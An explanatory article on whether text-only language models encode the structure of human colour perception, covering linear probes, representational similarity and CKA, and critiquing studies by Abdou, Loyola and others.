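# How language models represent colours and other abstract concepts, and what their text drawings reveal

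## What it means for a language model to represent a colour

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a large collection of writing. It does this by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers to assign probabilities to the next word or to a blanked-out word. If the collection contains no pictures, the model's only information about red comes from text, such as sentences about wine, brake lights and embarrassment. These sentences don't obviously place red nearer to orange than to blue. Yet the numbers that a model computes for "red" can be closer to those for "orange" than to those for "blue", just as red looks closer to orange to people with ordinary colour vision. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) found a partial match of this kind between colour words in several models and a standard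 map of human colour perception.

The claim that a language model "represents" colour can mean several things, some much stronger than others. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a model encodes a word.

### From a word to a list of numbers

To process the sentence "the skirt is red", the program first cuts it into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A common word like "red" is usually one token, while a rarer word like "turquoise" may be split into two or three. The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token. At this point, the list for "red" is the same as it would be in "the account is in the red".

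The list then goes through a stack of processing steps, the layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, so that "skirt" can leave a trace at the position of "red". A small network, the MLP, then transforms the result at each position separately. Both steps add to the list and neither replaces it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying models' internal workings, write the update as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

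h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state, the list of numbers that layer ℓ outputs. The model uses the last hidden state to compute probabilities for the missing or next token.

A model therefore has no single list of numbers for red. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, studied six models with between 26 and 42 layers, whose hidden states contain from 2,048 to 3,584 numbers. A 26-layer model produces 27 lists for one occurrence of "red", counting the initial lookup, and another 27 when the word appears in a new sentence. Anyone who wants to compare colours has to pick a layer and decide what to average. Abdou and colleagues tried the bare word, then averages over randomly chosen sentences, then averages over fixed frames such as "the ‹object›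 is ‹colour›", which put every colour word in the same contexts. If a word split into several tokens, they averaged the pieces. Loyola and colleagues averaged, at every layer, over all the tokens of a description such as "dark green". The choice matters because colour words rarely appear without context in training, and Abdou and colleagues got erratic results using bare words.

A text-only model learns only from text and code. A vision-language model also takes images, which an additional network converts into lists of numbers that the model can process together with the words. Loyola and colleagues compared five text-only models and added a vision-language model, PaliGemma2, to see whether images change how a model arranges colours.

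Pictures might supply grounding, a connection between a word and what it refers to that does not run through other words alone. A child who hears "red" while looking at a tomato has such a connection, but someone who knows only that red is the colour of blood and lies next to orange does not. How much it takes to ground a word is unsettled. In *Use and usability*, a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) treat a dependable link between internal states and things in the world as a starting point, and add that the format of those states and the agent's bodily activity may also matter. The vocabulary is unsettled too. Loyola and colleagues speak of "perceptual grounding" when a model's colour distances resemble human ones. That resemblance is better called perceptual alignment, because it concerns only how the colours lie relative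 to one another, and a model could have it without any link from the word "red" to red things.

### Why researchers test colour

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different instances or contexts. Their examples include "a dog" and "the colour red". Unlike "dog", which refers to a kind of object, "red" refers to a property that bricks, tomatoes and flags share. Colour is abstract in the sense that grasping it requires setting aside everything else about the brick. In another sense it is highly concrete, because one can point to a sample and people perceive it through a single sense.

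Three, like a colour, is a property that many things share, in this case collections, but it has no look, since three knocks are as much three as three apples. Its structure is also fully present in writing, because sums are text, so a text-only model that put three between two and four would be copying an order stated in its training data. Texts often discuss fear and joy too, but nobody can hold up a sample of fear, and the usual maps of emotion rest on people's ratings of how pleasant or how agitated a feeling is. Colour, by contrast, has an agreed perceptual standard outside language. Researchers can therefore measure how closely a model matches that standard, and a match needs an explanation.

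The standard starts from three attributes of colour. Hue is a colour's position on the colour wheel, which runs from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. Lightness runs from black to white. Chroma is how strongly a colour differs from a grey of the same lightness, so brick dust has less chroma than a red fire engine. In the early twentieth century, the American painter Albert Munsell arranged physical colour samples by these attributes in steps meant to look equal. Researchers who study colour naming still use a chart of 330 such samples, called the Munsell chips.

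CIELAB, which the International Commission on Illumination published in 1976, turns the same idea into coordinates. L gives lightness from 0 to 100, a runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and b from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). Chroma is the distance from the grey axis, √(a² + b²), and hue is the angle around it. The difference between two colours is, in the simplest version, the ordinary straight-line distance:

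ΔE = √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²)

Suppose a red has the coordinates (50, 65, 40) and an orange (65, 40, 65). Both have a chroma of about 76. They differ by 15 in lightness and about 27 degrees in hue, and ΔE is √(225 + 625 + 625), or 38.4. Loyola and colleagues give about 2.3 as the just-noticeable difference, the smallest that people can detect under controlled viewing, so people can easily tell these two colours apart.

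Equal distances in CIELAB do not always look equal, especially among blues, and straight-line distance is a poor guide to perceived difference once colours are more than about ten units apart. The colours that ordinary words name are nearly always further apart than that. CIELAB is therefore more reliable for judging whether two reds are almost the same than for judging whether green or blue is further from red.

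A colour word also needs a position on the map before anyone can compare it with a model's hidden state. Abdou and colleagues placed each word at the average position of the chips that people called by that name, using a survey in which 51 speakers of American English named each of the 330 chips. Reducing a word to one point loses information about the範囲 of colours it covers. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) points out, in a discussion of vision models, that human colour categories are graded and unequal in extent. "Green", for example, covers a broad area. The paper also draws on earlier research to argue for judging alignment by several measures instead of a single score.

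### Decodable, structured, used

The claim that a language model represents colour can be read in three ways. The weakest reading is that colour is decodable, meaning that someone with access to the model's hidden states could work out which colour is in question. A stronger reading is that the states are arranged as colours are, with similar colours close together. The strongest is that the model uses this arrangement, so that its output depends on where a state lies within it.

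Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish three levels of representation in brains and machines: states that carry information, states that carry it in a usable format, and states that the system actually uses. By the first standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are, because it carries information about their excitement. A language model meets this standard almost trivially, since different words produce different hidden states and something in the state for "red" is bound to distinguish it from the state for "blue". Most published results on colour are at the second level. Baker and colleagues place both simple decoders and comparisons of distance tables there, because each tests for information in a form that a later stage of processing could easily use. Neither method shows whether a later stage does use it.

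A model can represent colour under one of the three readings but not another. If its hidden states for eighteen colour words all lay equally far from one another, a decoder could identify every colour without error, but the states would form no colour wheel and no neighbourhood of warm colours. A model's states could also form a perfect wheel that later layers do not use. Barez and colleagues warn about this kind of unused information left over from earlier processing. A model might also complete "ripe tomatoes are" correctly from a stored association between two words, without any arrangement of colours.

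To show that a model uses a representation, researchers have to change the hidden state while the model runs and check whether the output changes as predicted, a technique called steering. If the model stores only a label for each colour, swapping the state for "red" with the state for "blue" might turn tomatoes into blueberries in the output, which would show that the label matters. If the model relies on how the colours are arranged relative to each other, moving "red" part of the way towards "yellow" should produce something that behaves like orange. If the output doesn't change, the model may still use the information, because it may hold other copies that the edit left intact.

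Some philosophers ask for still more. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023: a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the state can misrepresent the property. For colour, misrepresentation would mean that replacing the model's state for red with its state for blue leads to the errors expected if the model had mistaken a red thing for a blue one. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts criteria similar to the first two but rejects the third as a test, on the grounds that misrepresentation does not by itself explain a failure. The dispute makes little difference to the experiments, because on either account an edit that makes a model err about colour in the predicted way is good evidence that the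 model uses the information.

### Reading a colour off with a linear probe

The standard tool for decoding is the linear probe. Researchers collect hidden states for words whose colours they know, and fit a simple formula that turns a state h into a prediction:

ŷ = W·h + b

For colour, ŷ could be the three CIELAB coordinates. Each coordinate is then a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, plus a constant. Fitting the probe means finding the weights W and constants b that minimise the error, without changing the model itself. Probes are deliberately simple because the more a probe can compute, the less we can infer about the model from the probe's success.

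Even this formula can give misleading results. With eighteen colour words and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state, it has far more weights than values to fit. Barring coincidences among the states, some choice of weights will reproduce any coordinates for the eighteen words exactly, even random ones. A perfect fit to the training words is therefore no evidence that the states represent colour. The informative test uses words that were not in the training set, because the probe can predict their coordinates better than chance only if there is some regularity in the states.

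The problem also arises with concepts other than colour, and the best-known remedy comes from research on grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or adjective, from ELMo, an early text-only model. For a control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels, which it kept wherever it occurred. These labels contain no grammatical information, so a probe can do well on them only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is their term for the real score minus the control score.

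A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A larger probe with one intermediate layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Because the larger probe learned the control's meaningless labels nearly as well as the real ones, its score on the real task is little evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first of ELMo's contextual layers than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), plausibly because the identity of the word is easier to extract from the first layer, which helps a probe that relies on memorisation. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a probe is like a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as on materials.

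Abdou and colleagues applied the idea to colour by shuffling the CIELAB coordinates among the chips and fitting the probe again. The test rules out some flukes but is less strict than the original. In the grammar experiment, the same words appeared in training and testing, so a probe could score well by memorising them. Abdou and colleagues scored their probe on chips held out of training, and no probe of any size can predict the shuffled coordinates of those chips, so a low control score is easy to get.

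Control tasks can themselves mislead, because they assume that hidden states cannot contain the random labels and that any success must therefore come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task of this type, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to that assumption. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a layer in which a linear probe cannot find hue may lack hue or may store it in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

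### Comparing two tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis compares two systems without training anything. The researcher takes the same items in both systems, lists the distance between every pair of items in each, and checks whether the two lists agree. The method comes from neuroscience, where, as *Representational geometry* explains, it lets researchers compare two brain regions without knowing which measuring point in one corresponds to which in the other. For the same reason, it can compare hidden states of 2,048 numbers with colours that have three coordinates.

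The following example shows the whole procedure using the red and orange from above, a green at (50, −50, 30) and a blue at (40, 10, −50). These four colours make six pairs. The CIELAB distances below are calculated with the formula, and the model distances are invented for illustration.

| Pair | CIELAB distance | Rank | Model distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red–orange | 38.4 | 1 | 0.12 | 1 |
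| orange–green | 97.7 | 2 | 0.31 | 5 |
| green–blue | 100.5 | 3 | 0.18 | 2 |
| red–blue | 105.9 | 4 | 0.22 | 3 |
| red–green | 115.4 | 5 | 0.27 | 4 |
| orange–blue | 121.4 | 6 | 0.35 | 6 |

The two distance columns are on different scales, so only the ranks matter. The rank differences are 0, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 12. For n pairs, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 72/210, or 0.66. A score of 1 would mean identical order, 0 no relation, and −1 reversed order. Abdou and colleagues used a similar measure, Kendall's tau, which is based on how often both columns put two rows of the table in the same order. The columns agree in 12 of the 15 comparisons and disagree in 3, so tau is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.60. All three disagreements involve orange–green, which this imaginary model puts much too far apart.

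To check whether a correlation of 0.66 could be due to chance, one can reassign the four colour names within the model's table in every possible way and compute the score each time. There are 24 possible assignments, including the correct one. In this example, two of the wrong assignments match human colour space better than the correct one does, both scoring 0.77. One of them swaps red with orange and green with blue. Three of the 24 assignments therefore score at least 0.66, so a random assignment would do so one time in eight.

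Adding colours quickly makes a chance match less likely. Abdou and colleagues compared 18 words, which make 153 pairs and more than six quadrillion possible labellings. When they shuffled the colour positions at random, the correlations were no longer significant. However, the pairs are not independent, because each word appears in 17 of them and one badly placed colour worsens the match for all 17.

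## Colour words in text-only models and the human colour space

The partial match that Abdou and colleagues found is based on eighteen English words. The 51 speakers in their naming survey could answer with any single word, and they gave 122 different ones, including "puke" and "seafoam". Most of these are rarely used as colour names, so Abdou and colleagues kept only the words that occurred at least 100 times in the nearly 17,000 answers. That left the basic colour terms, such as red and blue, and some other familiar words, such as turquoise, maroon and lavender.

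Abdou and colleagues took hidden states from the large versions of three text-only models that were standard at the time. BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in blanked-out words, and ELECTRA learns by spotting words that another program has swapped into a sentence. They built a vector (a list of numbers) for each colour word from fixed sentence frames, combining three frames with 122 nouns for things that come in many colours, such as fans and skirts. Every colour word appeared in the same 366 sentences, and they averaged its hidden states over those sentences separately for each layer.

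They also scored two much simpler kinds of word vector. One is a record of which words occur near each other, measured by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) · P(c)) ]

If "wine" appears near "red" eight times as often as it would by chance, the PMI of the pair is 3 (using base-2 logarithms). The vector for "red" lists this value for every word in the vocabulary, counting neighbours up to one, two or three words away. The other kind, fastText, learns a compact vector for each word from its neighbours and from the letter sequences inside it. Both kinds are static, meaning that a word has the same vector in every sentence.

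### How far the similarity tables agree

For each set of vectors, Abdou and colleagues computed the similarity of every pair of colour words and compared the results with similarities in CIELAB. They converted each CIELAB distance d into a similarity with exp(−0.001·d²), a formula from the psychology of categorisation that treats all colours beyond a certain distance as simply different. Two colours 38 units apart get a similarity of 0.24, and two colours 100 units apart get practically zero. The choice of formula does not affect the result, because Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the pairs, which the formula preserves.

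| Vectors | Best layer, tau | Mean over layers, tau | Best layer, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, bare word | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| BERT, random sentences | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| BERT, fixed frames | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa, bare word | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| RoBERTa, random sentences | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| RoBERTa, fixed frames | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| ELECTRA, bare word | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
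| ELECTRA, random sentences | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| ELECTRA, fixed frames | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| fastText | 0.23 | – | 0.72 |
| PMI, one word away | 0.14 | – | 0.72 |
| PMI, two words away | 0.11 | – | 0.70 |
| PMI, three words away | 0.17 | – | 0.71 |

A tau of 0.26 means that the two tables put about 63 out of 100 comparisons in the same order, compared with 50 expected by chance. The correlation is therefore weak, but it differed significantly from zero in most layers, as did the scores for fastText and for the widest PMI window. The highest score in the table, RoBERTa's 0.33 for bare words, is significant at the 0.001 level but is the least trustworthy, because RoBERTa's average across layers in that condition is 0.02. Picking the best of about two dozen layers inflates a model's score in any condition. FastText's static vectors have no layers to pick from, and their single score of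 0.23 is higher than every model's layer average in every condition.

The agreement comes mainly from broad groups of colours. In both BERT's table and CIELAB, violet's nearest neighbours include purple, lavender, pink and orange, and its furthest include aqua, olive, black and gray. Within such groups, Abdou and colleagues found no consistent agreement about which colours are closer to each other.

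### What the linear map can prove

The last column of the table looks far more impressive. Here Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear probe that predicts the CIELAB coordinates of a chip, choosing weights W to minimise

‖XW − Y‖² + α·‖W‖₁

where X holds one vector per chip, Y holds the true coordinates, and the second term penalises large weights. The score is the share of variance that the probe explains on held-out chips, minus its score when the coordinates are shuffled. All the scores lie between 0.70 and 0.78, and Abdou and colleagues concluded that the word vectors themselves contain the colour information.

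That conclusion does not follow, because of how they made the chip vectors. A language model has no vector for a chip, so they averaged the vectors of the words that people had used for it. If 40 speakers call a chip "blue" and 11 call it "turquoise", its vector is 40/51 of the "blue" vector plus 11/51 of the "turquoise" vector. In matrix form X = PT, where P holds the naming shares (330 chips by 18 words) and T holds the 18 word vectors. The prediction is then

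XW = P(TW)

A probe with this many weights can fit 18 words exactly, because some W makes TW equal to any given 18-by-3 table of values. Without the penalty, the best fit would therefore depend only on P, that is, on how Americans name colour chips, and 18 lists of random numbers would fit as well as BERT's.

Holding out chips doesn't help, because the training set contains other chips with the same names. The shuffled coordinates don't help either, because every set of vectors fails on them. The penalty leaves some room for the arrangement of the word vectors to matter, which may explain the small differences between 0.70 and 0.78. But the linear map can score well even when that arrangement doesn't resemble the colour space. For the bare words, the similarity tables averaged over layers have almost no correlation with colour (tau of 0.01 or 0.02), but the map still scores 0.73 for BERT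 and RoBERTa and 0.64 for ELECTRA.

The same reservation applies to their finding that 30 to 40 of the numbers in a hidden state are enough to explain about 0.7 of the variance in the chips' coordinates. Eighteen vectors span at most 18 independent directions, so a small subspace was bound to be enough.

Similar problems occur outside colour. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed two hidden coordinates through a network with random, untrained weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly. But the coordinates explained only about 20% of the variation in the network's states, compared with 99% in a network trained to make them easy to read. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) reports that, for every property tested on a standard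 set of concepts, a linear boundary separates the word vectors of concepts that have the property from those of concepts that lack it. It reports the same result for random vectors.

The similarity tables are the better evidence in the 2021 study, despite their modest scores, because 18 words are hardly enough to test a linear map on words it was not fitted on.

### Warm colours and how people use colour words

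Abdou and colleagues found that warm colours, the reds, oranges and yellows, matched CIELAB better on average than cool ones. The probe did worst on chips that most people call green or blue. They connected this with work by Gibson, Futrell and colleagues, who had argued in 2017 that people communicate warm colours more efficiently. The measure imagines a speaker who names a chip c and a listener who has to guess which chip it was:

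S(c) = Σ P(w|c) · log₂ (1 / P(c|w))

The sum runs over the words w that speakers use for the chip, and a low value means that the listener learns a lot from the name. If a word fits 16 chips equally well, the listener needs 4 more bits to identify the right one, and if it fits 64, the listener needs 6. "Green" covers many chips, so it identifies any one of them poorly. Gibson and colleagues attributed the advantage of warm colours to what people need to talk about, since objects tend to be warm-coloured and backgrounds cool.

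Part of the connection is again built into the design, so it is at most partial evidence that text contains more usable information about the colours people have more reason to tell apart. Chips that nearly everyone calls "green" have nearly the same vector, so the probe has to predict nearly the same colour for all of them and cannot pick out the right one. The imaginary listener also does badly on these chips. Both results would follow from the breadth of the word "green", even if the language model contributed nothing.

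*The Shades of Meaning*, a Stanford student project by Xu and Chung, provides some independent support. Working with 2,054 separate colour names, they also recovered warm colours more accurately than cool ones, in both English and Chinese. Many greens came out too yellow or too blue, and cyan came out as a dark green. But they judged this from recoloured images and give no separate scores for warm and cool names.

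How a word is used in sentences also seems to matter. Colour words that often occur in fixed combinations, as "red" does in "red tape", matched CIELAB less well. Words that often modify a noun matched better, as did those that fill a wider variety of grammatical roles. This makes sense, because "red tape" contains no information about how red looks, while in "a red skirt" any other colour could replace "red". Abdou and colleagues say that such differences partly mediate the match, but they can show only a correlation with 18 words, several of which also differ in frequency and breadth of meaning.

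### Nearly a million colour names

A study of eighteen common words leaves out other names people give colours, such as "funeral roses" and "mysterious skyscape". Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, collected 953,522 pairs of a colour and an English name of up to five words from a website where users invent names for colours. They scored each name for concreteness, using published word ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, and for subjectivity, using a rule-based program. "Red pine brown" gets 4.3 for concreteness and "mysterious skyscape" gets 1.9. The subjectivity program is crude and gives "mathematically perfect purple" the highest possible score.

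Loyola and colleagues repeated the 2021 approach with BERT, RoBERTa and T5. They fitted a linear map from names to colours, compared similarity tables, and added optimal transport, a method that searches for a way to pair names with colours so that similar names get similar colours. The match was low throughout and fell as the names became more subjective. fastText again did well.

For the other comparison, Loyola and colleagues left colour coordinates out of the model's task. They gave the model a few examples of the form "X is darker than Y" and had it fill the gap in a new sentence from a list of 81 comparatives. They derived the right answers from the actual colours and scored the models by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer in the model's ranking. For example, right answers in positions 1, 2 and 4 would give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or about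 0.58. The models did surprisingly well, often ranking the right comparative first, and subjective colour names hardly lowered the score.

Names for yellows show the same contrast on a small scale. Names about taxis, the sun and bananas had separate alignment scores of 0.53, 0.81 and 0.74. Pooling the three groups lowered the score to 0.45, while the reciprocal rank, which was between 0.77 and 0.88 for the separate groups, only fell to 0.68. Names within a group share an anchor, such as "banana", and differ in what modifies it, so one simple map can fit them all. A map for the pooled groups must also place the anchors correctly.

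Loyola and colleagues suggest that the models have learned relations between colours from language but cannot translate them into colour coordinates, and that subjective names may require grounding. However, the comparative task may simply be easier. A model can infer that "rotten meat red" is darker than "ripe red pepper" from what "rotten" and "ripe" usually suggest. If "darker" and "lighter" account for most of the right answers, a model could also score high by learning from the examples in the prompt to always rank those two words first. This would work equally well for subjective names, which is consistent with the results.

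The weak fit for subjective names could also arise because a single user chose the colour for each name, such as "funeral roses", whereas the 2021 study averaged the choices of many speakers for each word. Sighted people would often guess these colours wrong. Xu and Chung each guessed the colours of ten names from their own, less whimsical collection. One's guesses explained 56% of the variance in the true colours, and the other's were slightly less accurate than always picking the average colour. Without a human score on the same names, a model's low score can't show that it fails because it can't see.

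It is unclear how much the alignment depends on whether a name contains a colour word. About 43% of the names do, and with BERT the linear map scored 0.401 on those and 0.381 on the rest. But in 2026 Loyola and colleagues, using a different measure and newer models, found that peak alignment was three to four times as high for descriptions with a basic colour term as for those without.

### What simpler word vectors already contain

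Static vectors also come from text, so their success, if anything, strengthens the case that models can learn about colour from text. Even a count of neighbouring words recovers some of the structure, because of how colour words share contexts. But the success of static vectors weakens the claim that a large model builds up a colour space through its layers of processing. Abdou and colleagues wrote that large-scale pretraining captures the structure markedly better than simple counts. That is fair when its score of 0.26 is compared with the best PMI score, 0.17, but not when it is compared with fastText's 0.23.

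Xu and Chung made the comparison with far more names and tested their probe on names it had not seen. The probe explained 59.5% of the variance in the colours using GloVe, another static method, and 59.7% using Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. When they shuffled the labels, the score fell below zero. This test is stricter than the one with 18 words, though imperfect, because an unseen name like "saffron yellow" can share a word with names in the training set.

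Larger models did somewhat better. Abdou and colleagues found that they matched CIELAB more closely than smaller ones, and in Xu and Chung's tests Llama-3 rose from 55.4% with eight billion parameters to 62.6% with 70 billion. Only the larger version beat GloVe, but the smaller one ran in a compressed form, which may have lowered its score slightly.

The gap between static word vectors and larger models is wider for geography than for colour. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) predicted the coordinates of places from their names. Static vectors explained 50 to 59% of the variance and Llama-2-7B about 87%. When Barenholtz removed the information that indicated the country from Llama-2's hidden states, the figure dropped to 1% or less, so the model's advantage lay mostly in assigning places to the right country. Barenholtz did not test colour, but the 2021 similarity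 tables show the same pattern. They group violet with the right colours without reliably ordering the colours within that group. A larger model could improve such a score by sorting colours into families more accurately, without learning anything finer about how they look.

Xu and Chung's near-tie may also have underestimated the large models, because it was based on hidden states from only the final layer. Loyola and colleagues later tested newer models layer by layer and found that the match with CIELAB peaks early and is about 80% weaker by the final layer.

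## Colour from the first layer to the last

Two studies from 2026 measured how closely models' representations of colour match human perception at each layer. Both found that the match fades towards the output, but they report very different patterns in the earlier layers. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, report a colour wheel that is barely visible at first, forms by the early-middle layers and then loses its shape. Loyola and colleagues report a match with CIELAB that is weak even at its best. In three of their models, the match is best at layer 0, the initial lookup before any processing.

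### Colour names, averaged over their tokens

Loyola and colleagues tested Gemma-2 in two sizes (two and nine billion parameters), Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and the vision-language model PaliGemma2-3B. Their main dataset contains 8,521 descriptions from a colour-naming study in ten languages, mostly plain ones like "light orange". Of these, 4,677 are in English and only 164 in Portuguese. The second dataset has 21,364 names in six languages from a website where users invent them, such as "sand love" or "garden's darkest night". The third has 122 Munsell chips. As described earlier, they averaged over each text's tokens, which is called mean pooling.

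They then compared the averages with CIELAB by centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Like representational similarity analysis, CKA compares two tables over the same items, but it uses the sizes of the similarities and not just their order. The first step turns every distance d into a similarity:

K(i, j) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σ²)

Here σ is the median distance in the table. A pair at the median distance gets a similarity of 0.61, a pair at half that distance 0.88, and a pair at twice that distance 0.14. The next step, centring, subtracts the row and column averages, so that a table in which everything resembles everything else earns no credit. Finally, one multiplies the matching entries of the two centred tables, adds up the products and divides by the overall size of both tables:

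CKA = Σ K̄₁(i, j) · K̄₂(i, j) / (‖K̄₁‖ · ‖K̄₂‖)

A score of 1 means that the tables are identical apart from scale, and 0 means that they have nothing in common.

The chips scored higher than the descriptions and kept more of their score in late layers. Because there are so few chips, Loyola and colleagues suspected an effect of sample size. When they repeated the measurement on five random samples of 122 English descriptions, most of the chips' advantage disappeared. The first three columns of numbers below are averages over those samples. The last two come from a separate comparison of descriptions with and without one of the eleven basic English colour terms.

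| Model | Peak CKA | Layer of peak | Final CKA | Peak with basic term | Peak without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.257 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.408 | 0.098 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.254 | 4.4 | 0.169 | 0.403 | 0.097 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.240 | 0 | 0.140 | 0.356 | 0.090 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.242 | 0 | 0.103 | 0.374 | 0.090 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.202 | 0 | 0.079 | 0.310 | 0.072 |

For Gemma-2-2B, the comparison of basic terms covers only 27 descriptions with a basic term and 27 without, compared with 2,916 and 1,761 for the other models. Neither comparison includes PaliGemma2, so they don't show whether images help.

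### What a peak at layer 0 means

The lookup table at layer 0 is learned during training. It holds one static vector per token, and static word vectors such as fastText's already match CIELAB to some degree. If a model's best layer is layer 0, its colour arrangement comes from this table rather than from processing text, and its later layers match CIELAB less closely.

Averaging can also raise the score because some colour names share a word. At layer 0, the average for "dark green" is the vector for "dark" plus the vector for "green", divided by two (if each word is one token). It is therefore closer to the average for "light green", which includes the same "green" vector, than to the average for "bright red". The two greens are also closer in CIELAB, since people use "green" for colours that look alike. Shared words would raise the score even if the vectors for the eleven basic terms were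 all equally far from one another, and so held no information about how green relates to blue.

Shared words would also explain why descriptions with a basic term score about four times as high as those without one. The same eleven words recur in these descriptions, whereas "dull teal" and "shark skin" share no words with most other descriptions. Loyola and colleagues prefer the explanation that basic terms evoke canonical colour categories. Both explanations could be true, but the averages can't distinguish between them.

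Other research makes it plausible that the early peak comes from shared tokens. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested whether models represent a sentence as closer to its paraphrase or to a sentence that shares many of its words but has a different meaning. Shared words skewed the results at every depth, and token identity was easiest to recover from the earliest layers. Even models trained to judge sentence similarity did poorly when only an attribute such as a colour had changed. A test for colour could use only names that share no tokens and measure how much of the early peak remains.

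### How much of a score is chance

The four-colour example in the first section shows why a CKA score is hard to interpret by itself. The imaginary model's rank correlation with CIELAB was 0.66, but its CKA, calculated from the same distances, is 0.94. Averaged over all 24 ways of assigning the four names to the colours, the rank correlation is zero, as it should be, but the CKA is 0.62. The CKA is this high because every colour is perfectly similar to itself in both tables, and with so few colours these diagonal entries make up much of the score.

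More items reduce the problem, but it returns when each item comes with a very long list of numbers. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the simplest form of CKA between two unrelated sets of random numbers:

CKA ≈ P₁P₂ / √((P₁² + (N + 1)P₁) · (P₂² + (N + 1)P₂))

N is the number of items, and P₁ and P₂ are how many numbers describe each item in the two sets. For three CIELAB coordinates and a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, the floor is 0.15 with 122 items, 0.04 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 4,677. These figures are only a rough guide because the numbers in a hidden state vary together, which lowers the floor, and because Loyola and colleagues used a different kernel.

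Their own results nevertheless show the effect. In a separate test with up to 1,000 English descriptions, final-layer scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.10. With 122 descriptions from the same dataset, they ranged from 0.08 to 0.17, and every model scored 0.05 to 0.07 higher. Since a smaller sample can't make a model better at colour, unrelated data would probably also produce a good part of the final-layer scores in the table, so the table understates the decline. It shows a fall of between a third and two thirds from peak to final layer, compared with 56 to 88% for the larger sample.

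In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) propose to correct for this by shuffling the pairing of the items many times, computing the score for each shuffle, and counting only the part of the real score that exceeds the shuffled scores. If a study reports the best score from thirty layers, they also take the best of thirty in every shuffle, because the maximum over many layers is high partly by luck. Loyola and colleagues checked that shuffled data scored near zero, but their tables don't give a shuffled score for each layer.

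The study also doesn't estimate the highest score a model could reach. When two people call two different colours "green", the model receives the same text for both and gives them the same hidden state, so even a perfect model of colour language would score below 1. Whether 0.25 is weak depends on how far below 1 that maximum is. Loyola and colleagues advise using CKA to compare layers and not as an absolute measure of grounding, which is hard to reconcile with their main conclusion that grounding is weak.

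### Agreement across languages

Their other main result is about whether different languages arrange colours alike. For each pair of languages, they built a similarity table for matching colours from each language's descriptions, then computed the CKA between the two tables, which they call congruence.

| Model | Layer 0 | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
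| Gemma-2-9B | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Of these three depths, layer 0 has the highest agreement in every model. Loyola and colleagues attribute this to word pieces that languages share and to colour words appearing in similar contexts across languages. They think deeper layers add language-specific features, such as word order and local naming habits. The decline isn't steady, though, as Gemma-2-9B loses most of its agreement by the middle layer and then recovers much of it.

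This order is surprising, because studies of multilingual models usually place shared content in the middle layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that the early and late layers are mostly language-specific, with clusters that serve several languages between them. Martins and Dunn (2026) dispute this account in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* They compared translations of the same parliamentary speeches in Llama-3.2-1B and found that at the first, middle and last layers, 98 or 99% of sentences lay closest to the average for their own language.

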